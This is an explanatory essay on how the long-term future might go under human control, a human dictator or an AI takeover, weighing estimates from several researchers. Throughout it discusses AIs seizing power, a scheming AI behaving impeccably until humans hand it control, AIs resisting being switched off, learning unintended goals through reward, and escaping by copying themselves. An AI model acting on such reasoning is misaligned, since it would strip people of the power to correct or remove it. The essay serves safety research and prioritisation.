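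A government that wanted its constitution to last could train an AI to understand and enforce it, then give that AI control of the police and the army. The government would store copies in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Whenever the working AIs had learned enough that they might drift from the original, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill says this would be like summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. This doesn't require a world government, since two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way.

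People could also become more permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A dictator could instead design citizens who loved him, and wouldn't need to spy on them. Ordinary people might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and his neighbours might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

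An early division of power in space could last even without a dictator. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever gets it first can keep it for as long as they like. Settlers then wouldn't have to spend everything on weapons, but the first allocation would be extremely important. That allocation could happen soon after AI speeds up industry. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small craft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. A race within the solar system might come even earlier. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could grab the solar system's unclaimed resources, gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and outgrow all its rivals without a war.

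A ruler could gain permanent power without having the means to keep it forever at the start. Someone who can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last and carries a 5% risk of losing power, a regime has about a 25% chance of lasting a billion years, because it would need to survive only 27 periods. If the risk also halves with each period, the chance of lasting forever is about 90%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the early periods matter most.

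Rulers with decent motives would be tempted too, since few people would want to risk fascists taking over later. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, and that most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Losing the choice gradually

Humans could also lose the choice through gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Once AIs can fill these roles better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that can fund and defend itself with AIs has less reason to listen to voters.

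Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, but losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, firms run by AIs could use their money to lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-written news and entertainment made those laws seem normal. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone. People might have comfort, brilliant advisers and plenty of time to reflect, yet find that their conclusions had no effect on what happened.

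This argument is weaker if people own AIs that faithfully represent them. Someone who can't compete in business could have an AI run her firm, and could get better advice on how to vote than any citizen has now. But the AI would have to look after her interests even where neglecting them was more profitable, and the law would have to keep protecting her property after she had nothing else to offer. If many people gave up a little control to keep up with their rivals, the result could resemble Hanson's race long before anybody left the solar system.

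### Making time to think

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time deciding what it wants before transforming the universe. He called this the long reflection, and MacAskill has promoted it too. Ord didn't intend it as an exact plan, and freezing all progress for 1,000 years is hardly realistic.

*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), by Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that people could make more progress in a few years of reflection with AI assistance than in 1,000 years without it. The essay argues that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that settlers today might take factory farming.

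Waiting would lose very little if nobody exploited the delay. If probes could travel 10 billion light-years, leaving ten years late would shorten their reach by roughly 10 light-years. They would lose about 3 parts in a billion of the volume, or about a dozen galaxies out of 4 billion. A delay of 1,000 years would lose about 1,200 galaxies. These figures are rough because they ignore the expansion of space during the trip, but the case for thinking first would still be strong even if the loss were much larger.

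Christiano doubts that rivals would agree to stop competing while they think, since they would have to halt economic growth as well as wars. He suggests separating deliberation from competition instead. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could have aligned AIs that earn money and protect them while they work out what they want. Once they know, they would tell their AIs how to use whatever the AIs have gained. Neither would have to adopt the aims that are easiest to give an AI or the ideas that spread fastest.

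Alice and Bob would find it hard to separate reflection from competition completely. They need to talk to learn from each other, but each could use the conversation to manipulate the other, and whoever became smarter faster would have an advantage. Christiano also worries about losing the good that competition does by keeping people honest. Without competition, a community with terrible habits of thought could keep its resources forever and spend them on something nobody likes.

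Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, describes a broader goal, of which the long reflection is one possible version. A viatopia is a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares people today to lost travellers who don't know their destination but can see that they should climb to higher ground. His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The list is a reasonable guide to what would help, but it doesn't cover how to get rivals to agree to these conditions.

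### Who would enforce the wait

A rule against early settlement would have to be enforced against people who would rather leave early. In an email about his model, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that the resources needed to catch such people grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because the settlers at the front are already moving as fast as they can sustain. His correspondent, Wei Dai, thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Stopping a launch would be far easier than chasing it, so the rule would probably have to take effect while everyone was still near the Sun. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson likewise makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He notes that living things have so far coordinated only locally, within bodies and tribes.

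Waiting also has dangers. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that everyone might die in the meantime, and that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step argument has only about a 37% chance of being right throughout. The reader preferred to reflect and expand at the same time.

Shulman's probes suggest a way to do that. The probes could be instructed to settle each galaxy, leave most of it unused, and wait for orders. Expansion would then go ahead before anyone had decided what the galaxies are for. This would still leave open who was entitled to send the orders, and if star systems are easy to defend, that decision might last.

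An authority strong enough to prevent every unauthorised launch could also make its own aims permanent. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be hard to overturn while keeping many futures possible. Those two conditions conflict if the people who maintain stability also decide which futures are acceptable. Dividing the authority among several governments would make abuse harder, but would also give each a reason to suspect that another was preparing to launch first. Even a well-run wait might end without agreement about what is good.

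### A ruler without rivals

A single ruler, whether a human dictator or an AI that has taken over, wouldn't have this problem. With nobody to race except perhaps distant aliens, such a ruler could settle the galaxies at any convenient speed and leave their resources untouched while deciding how to use them. So the fear that competition will use up the universe's resources gives no general reason to prefer humans in control. If anything, it counts against broad human control, where many independent powers might all feel they had to launch first. Several misaligned AIs that shared power would be in much the same position as several human governments.

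Freedom from competition gives a ruler the opportunity to reflect but doesn't guarantee that the ruler will. A dictator can avoid anyone who disagrees with him, and an AI devoted to guarding its reward signal has a reason never to question that aim. But a ruler who did want to reflect could wait a million years and lose only about 0.03% of the reachable volume, by the same rough calculation as before.

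## How the comparison changes with who takes control

Davidson isn't sure that people should prefer a human ruler without rivals to an AI one, though most probably would. He starts with how people and AIs behave on average, then adjusts for the fact that a person or AI who took over the world would not be typical.

### Average people and average AIs

Davidson thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He argues that evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that everyday life still rewards many small selfish acts. Developers, by contrast, can choose what to reward in an AI. They can also monitor its behaviour in training, and even some of its thinking, far more closely than any parent can monitor a child.

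One reader of Davidson replied that people present themselves as nicer than they are, and that AIs with the same opportunities would do the same. The one difference the reader saw was that AI companies, like restaurant chains, have more reputation to lose, which is why chains often treat customers better than lone owners do. But an AI that ruled the world wouldn't need a reputation, so its good behaviour would have to come from what it cared about.

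### What a takeover reveals about an AI

We know roughly how much human values vary, but much less about what future AIs will want. Davidson first accounts for this with two bell curves, one for humans' values and one for AIs', and a threshold for how bad an agent's values must be before it seizes power. The AIs' curve has the better average but is much wider.

If μ is a group's average score, σ is its spread and t is the line, the average score of those who seize power is

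μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ

φ(z) is the height of a standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of z. In an example with invented scores, the line is at −2.

| | Average of all | Spread | Proportion who would seize power | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

The AIs are better than the humans on average, but the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do, mostly because the AIs have a wider spread. If their spread were 1.5 instead of 3, the AIs that took over would average about −2.6, close to the average for humans who take over.

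Davidson then says that the line is in slightly the wrong place, because whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its restraint, such as its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. To add this to the illustration, suppose the least restrained 2.3% of humans and the least restrained 16% of AIs take over, and let ρ be the correlation between restraint and good values. The average score of those who seize power is then μ − ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z), with z as before.

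| Correlation (ρ) | Humans who take over | AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Below a correlation of about 0.45, the AIs do better. Davidson gives a reason to expect a low correlation for AIs: restraint may be harder to instil than good values. An AI has a reason to resist being switched off whether it wants to cure diseases or collect keys.

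Davidson also doubts that AIs would want anything very alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both pick up. One commenter answered that AIs trained by reward often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, and that people may find these goals harder to recognise as AIs become more complex. A second commenter thought this conflated two questions, since a person could still be able to describe an AI's unintended goal. But the second commenter did see some evidence against Davidson, because when researchers replace part of a network with a program that does what they believe the part does, the substitute often fails.

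### What a takeover reveals about a person

The human curve may also have a long bad tail. Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If people with these traits are both the least restrained and the least kind, the correlation is high for humans. With a correlation of 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the illustration gives −1.9 for the human ruler and −0.4 for the AI.

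Humans are also more likely than AIs to be cruel on purpose, since some want revenge and some enjoy other people's pain. An AI with a strange goal might neglect everyone, but it would have no special reason to torture anyone, and developers will try not to reward cruelty. On a scale-sensitive view, this difference could outweigh a good deal of wasted resources, because cruelty can make a galaxy's value negative, which is worse than wasting it.

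Davidson thinks competence also matters a great deal. A dictator might make a disastrous commitment by mistake or mishandle a threat, while an AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid such mistakes. A dictator who followed AI advice could avoid them as well, but dictators tend not to take advice. In the human's favour, a dictator might become kinder after taking control. Ruthless people are often ruthless because it helps them get ahead, and someone with total power and unlimited wealth has less to gain from mistreating others.

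### Training for work

Davidson's most serious doubt about his own argument is about how companies will train future AIs. Today's models seem kind partly because people reward them for being helpful, harmless and honest. But as companies run out of text from the internet, they may train AIs mostly on automated tasks such as programming, games and AI research, where a program checks the result and the training doesn't reward kindness.

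That kind of training could produce an AI that likes clear plans and tidy code, wants to make progress every minute, and hates to see a project running late. An AI with those drives might fill the future with extremely well-organised projects of no value to anyone. Davidson expects some training in kindness to continue, so he thinks such AIs would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards. That value depends on whether their kindness is unlimited and stronger than their other unlimited drives, as the earlier arithmetic of weak drives showed.

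The mixture would probably vary by job. An AI counsellor would get plenty of training in kindness, while an AI that plans shipping routes might get very little. Davidson suggests training programming AIs in a simulated company, where they deal with colleagues and customers and somebody occasionally checks how they treat them. This would cost more than an automatic test, but it might make the AI less likely to take over and better at ruling if it did.

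### How hard alignment is

The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. Evhub would accept the argument if companies trained AIs mainly on human text, with a little feedback, but expected much more training on results, like that used for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. When Davidson asked whether this affected only the chance of a takeover or also how bad one would be, evhub answered that it affected both.

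The two effects compound. To use invented numbers, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AIs take over in 5% of easy worlds and 50% of hard ones. About 91% of takeovers then happen in hard worlds. If a takeover is worth 60% as much as human control in an easy world and nothing in a hard one, the average takeover is worth about 5% as much as human control. With the same takeover rates, even someone who is 90% sure that alignment is easy should expect slightly more than half of takeovers to happen in hard worlds. So someone who is confident in today's friendly models shouldn't automatically extend that confidence to an AI that has seized power.

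Another commenter went further, arguing that training doesn't select among a capable AI's possible goals, so its goals will be close to random. On this view, a takeover adds almost no evidence about the AI's values, because they were almost certainly bad already. One reply was that developers can still shape an AI's values by choosing its training data. This is the disagreement about what goals training gives an AI, and Davidson's comparison can't settle it.

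### Which worlds to compare

One reader complained that people ask how well the future could go under human control, when someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs to know how well it would usually go. Another reader refined this point, arguing that extra work on alignment makes a difference only in worlds close to the boundary between success and failure, so the useful comparison is between worlds where alignment barely succeeds and worlds where it barely fails.

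An AI that is barely misaligned has probably kept some human values, and humans who barely keep control are probably disorganised, for the reason MacAskill borrowed from Trammell. Both points narrow the gap between human control and AI takeover, so a little more alignment work probably does less good than comparing an average human future with an average AI takeover suggests. Alignment work that fails to prevent a takeover might still improve the AIs that take over.

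The comparison changes again for someone who guards an AI company's computers. Anyone who stole the trained model would have to be able and willing to break into a large corporation. One commenter thought such a thief would probably do worse than an AI that took over, but people who controlled a well-guarded AI would probably do better.

Takeover by a human and takeover by an AI are not completely separate. A human dictator would see, decide and act through AIs, and might alter his own mind until he was hardly human. An AI that took over would begin inside a company full of people. One reader expected human rulers to be safer because they sleep, die and need love. The reply was that superhuman AI might free a dictator from sleep and death.

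### A dictator who doesn't care about galaxies

A cruel ruler might do little harm on a cosmic scale if his cruelty is local. One commenter argued that power-hungry people often have terrible plans for those around them but rarely care what happens in other galaxies. In that case, the places the ruler can see would be bad, the region he can easily communicate with would be somewhat better, and most of the universe could be pretty good.

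Another commenter thought this was obviously wrong. Most people have views about how everyone else should live, and some of those views are ugly. Even a dictator who wanted only power might send probes to all the galaxies and store their energy so that he could survive as long as physics allows, and he would have no reason to let other people use it up.

Few people have detailed wishes about distant galaxies, as the first commenter says, but a dictator's indifference helps only if he lets somebody else use those galaxies. He might do so because his friends ask, or because an AI adviser suggests it and he doesn't mind. He probably won't if he wants the galaxies' energy to prolong his own life. A dictator whose wants can be satisfied with limited resources could be one of the better rulers on a cosmic scale, even if he was horrible to live under.

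### What happens to people on Earth

People who care mainly about those alive today have a stronger reason to fear the AI. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then alive in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. The others might survive because the AIs care about them slightly, or because other powerful beings would reward the AIs for keeping them alive.

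A commenter argued that a human ruler is much less likely than an AI to kill everyone, since almost nobody wants that and most human desires involve other people. For example, a dictator who wants to be loved or feared needs people to love or fear him. Another commenter thought a dictator might prefer AI companions, which could be funnier, friendlier and braver than any human. The first commenter still saw a large difference between oppression and extinction, because people who survive under a tyrant may eventually get a better government.

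### An AI that rules well

If all that matters is how cosmic resources end up being used, people might lose nothing from an aligned AI takeover. They might even gain, because human governments could otherwise ignore their citizens' better judgment forever.

If a superintelligent AI took control, people would lose the power to correct its mistakes. It might sincerely want to be nice to people and conclude, as one of Davidson's readers feared, that it should drug everyone into eternal bliss. If it had misunderstood what people would want, nobody could remove it, whereas an elected government with the same idea would face courts, newspapers and the next election.

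An AI in control would also have to decide whose reflection to follow. If Ana and Ben would reach different conclusions after a million years of thought, an AI that followed only Ana's would be little better for Ben than a takeover by Ana. It could divide the galaxies between them or look for a compromise, but then it would be settling a dispute they might have preferred to settle themselves.

Many people value self-government for its own sake and might still value it after reflection. If they did, an AI that served their considered wishes would have a reason to give power back. Another reader described a milder arrangement in which humanity appoints an AI guardian for a fixed term and can then replace it. Asked about this, Claude Sonnet 3.6 said it would be very reluctant to take power and would try to make itself unnecessary. That is the right answer, though models' stated values only weakly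 predict what they do.

### Handing over on purpose

Bentham's Bulldog wants something close to an aligned AI takeover, but with human consent. He wrote his essay while a visiting scholar at Forethought, whose newsletter published it in June 2026 as a personal guest post. He argues that AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than any human, and could make decisions faster than humans can. He compares handing them control to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them.

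He wants AIs that pursue the good, whatever it turns out to be, rather than AIs that preserve current human values. The AIs would look for moral facts and act on them or, if there are none, seek a compromise among the views that people would hold after reflection. His example is a parliament in which 50% are total utilitarians, 20% think an extra life is good only if its wellbeing exceeds some critical level, and 30% see no moral reason to create extra happy people.

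These groups could easily clash. Suppose the threshold is 5 units of wellbeing, and the way to get the most total wellbeing from the available resources is to create vast numbers of lives at 1 unit each. Total utilitarians would count each such life as adding 1 unit of value, while supporters of the threshold would count it as subtracting 4. A compromise might create fewer and happier people, or give each group its own galaxies. If the 30% needed only a negligible share, the other two groups could split nearly everything 50 to 20, or about 71% and 29%.

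Before any handover, he would want strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. He would also want them to have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, to be good at philosophy, and to have succeeded at less important work, such as running a company. He suggests preventing a power grab by requiring the leading AIs from several companies to agree on any major plan, while investigators check that they aren't colluding. He would also prefer an early handover to be reversible, with a legal procedure for humans to take back control.

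One objection to AI control is that humans would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future beings will probably be digital, so keeping power with humans could deny a say to far more beings. One route he favours is to give digital minds political rights, and they would gradually gain most of the votes as their numbers grew. Humans could keep the solar system and a large supply of resources, while AIs decided how to use the more distant galaxies.

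He thinks leaving humans in charge with AI advisers would be much worse, and compares it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But nobody can check a moral conclusion the way they can check who won a chess game, and the professional philosophers he would ask to judge an AI's ability might not be able to tell a correct argument from a brilliant but wrong one. He leaves most of this problem to later essays.

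He expects people to ignore AI advice about wild animals or digital minds because most people don't care much about doing whatever is best. But such people also have little reason to give power to an AI that would act on that advice, which is a problem for his argument. They might agree where they have nothing at stake, so the bargain over distant galaxies looks more realistic than a general handover.

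An AI that accepts power when people offer it hasn't shown the lack of restraint that a takeover reveals. This is evidence of better values only if an AI with bad values would have behaved differently. If a scheming AI expects humans to hand over the galaxies in 20 years, its best plan may be to behave impeccably until then. People would therefore need to understand the AI's motives directly, as well as observe its conduct.

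A ten-year delay would lose very little of the reachable volume. If the extra testing reduced the chance of choosing a bad AI by just one percentage point, the expected gain would be millions of times larger than that loss, provided that no other disaster became more likely in the meantime.

### Published guesses

Several people have estimated how well different rulers would use the future. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked for a standard argument for worrying about AI that he could criticise. Greenblatt suggested two essays, and in their discussion both guessed how much value would survive if AIs took control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, had ranked several outcomes in 2022. The table also includes some earlier estimates.

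| Who | What the guess measures | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, in Forethought | Expected value of the future if humanity survives, compared with the best feasible future | 5–10% |
| Soares, 2022 | Outcomes from best to worst | Humans with aligned superintelligence, humans without superintelligence, aliens with aligned superintelligence, misaligned AI |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Value compared with human control | Aliens 50–90%, AIs that take over 10–30% |
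| Barnett | Value compared with aligned AI built immediately | Unaligned AI built immediately 15%, aligned AI in 100 years 50%, unaligned AI in 100 years 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Value by his own standards after reflection | Other humans 5–20%, unaligned AIs 1–5% |
| Christiano, 2018 | Part of the value lost through misalignment that AIs would recover by doing good on their own terms | About 25% |
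| Bentham's Bulldog | A compromise among moral views, compared with the best future | Under 10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | A future that nobody guides by moral views, compared with the compromise | Under 10% |
| Redwood Research | Harm to people alive at an AI takeover | About 50% die in expectation, 25% chance of extinction |

These figures measure different things. MacAskill's is an average, so it could describe a 7% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing. He once put it below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after seeing arguments about convergence and trade, and then lowered it slightly. Bentham's Bulldog's two guesses imply that an unguided future would be worth less than 1% of the best one. Barnett was counting the people and relationships that exist now, so in his estimates waiting a century halves the value even of aligned AI. His figures therefore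 don't contradict his later argument that a total utilitarian has little reason to prefer humans.

Soares thinks the gaps in his ranking are enormous. He expects AI built with anything like current methods to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland, but guesses that aliens would produce something much better than an empty universe. He is less sure that unaided humans would do much better than aliens, partly because he doesn't know how many alien species would be conscious.

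Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs that learn from human writing. Greenblatt explained that his figure for AIs covers only those that have seized power, and that he expected to feel better about clever AIs that hadn't. He asked Barnett to imagine an AI that predicts text for the equivalent of 100 million years and whose developers then select it for getting results, even by tricking them.

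Greenblatt later wrote that he would be almost as happy with aliens who had something like altruism, happiness and moral thought as with a human society similar to ours. He would be quite unhappy with humans whose genes made them care only about paperclips, so loyalty to the human species doesn't explain his view.

### A worked decision

The guesses are rough, but they can still show which uncertainties matter to somebody choosing what to work on. Let p be the chance that humans keep control, h the value of human control and m the value of a misaligned takeover, both compared with the best feasible future. The expected value is

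V = p·h + (1 − p)·m

As an illustration, take p as 80% and h as 7%, near the middle of MacAskill's range. Raising the value of human control by one percentage point, from 7% to 8%, adds 0.8 points to V, because it helps in 80% of worlds. To gain as much by preventing takeovers, someone would have to cut the risk by

0.8 / (h − m)

percentage points, with h and m written as fractions.

| Value of misaligned control, compared with human control | Cut in takeover risk that would gain as much |
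|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 points |
| One fifth | 14 points |
| Half | 23 points |

The middle row uses a value inside Greenblatt's range of 10–30%. The last row would require cutting takeover risk by more than 20 points, which is impossible because the whole risk is 20 points. Once misaligned control is worth more than 3% of the best future, even eliminating takeovers would gain less than raising the value of human control from 7% to 8%. Making misaligned AIs better rulers would also help, but the value of their control would have to rise by 4 points to match that 0.8-point gain, because they rule in only 20% of worlds.

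This doesn't show that improving human control is the better project. A one-point rise requires making the average human future about 14% better, and nobody knows whether that is easier than cutting takeover risk by 11 points. The illustration also covers only the use of cosmic resources, so it leaves out the deaths that Redwood Research expects.

Davidson's argument matters here because "human control" includes human dictators. Suppose humans keep control in 80% of worlds. In 70% of all worlds, that control is broad and the future is worth 8% of the best possible one. In the other 10%, a dictator rules and the future is worth nothing. The average across worlds where humans keep control is still 7%. Suppose also that a future after AI takeover is worth 1%. Preventing a takeover then gains 7 percentage points of value if broad human control replaces it, but loses 1 if a dictator does.

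On these numbers, preventing AI takeovers does more good than harm unless dictators end up ruling more than seven eighths of the worlds where a takeover is prevented. If an AI takeover is worth 3.5% instead, the limit falls to about 56%. So someone can agree with Davidson that a human dictator would be worse than an AI and still have good reason to work on alignment, as long as somebody also makes it hard for one person to command the AIs. Guarding trained models against theft would help with that, and would also make it harder for an AI to escape by copying itself elsewhere.
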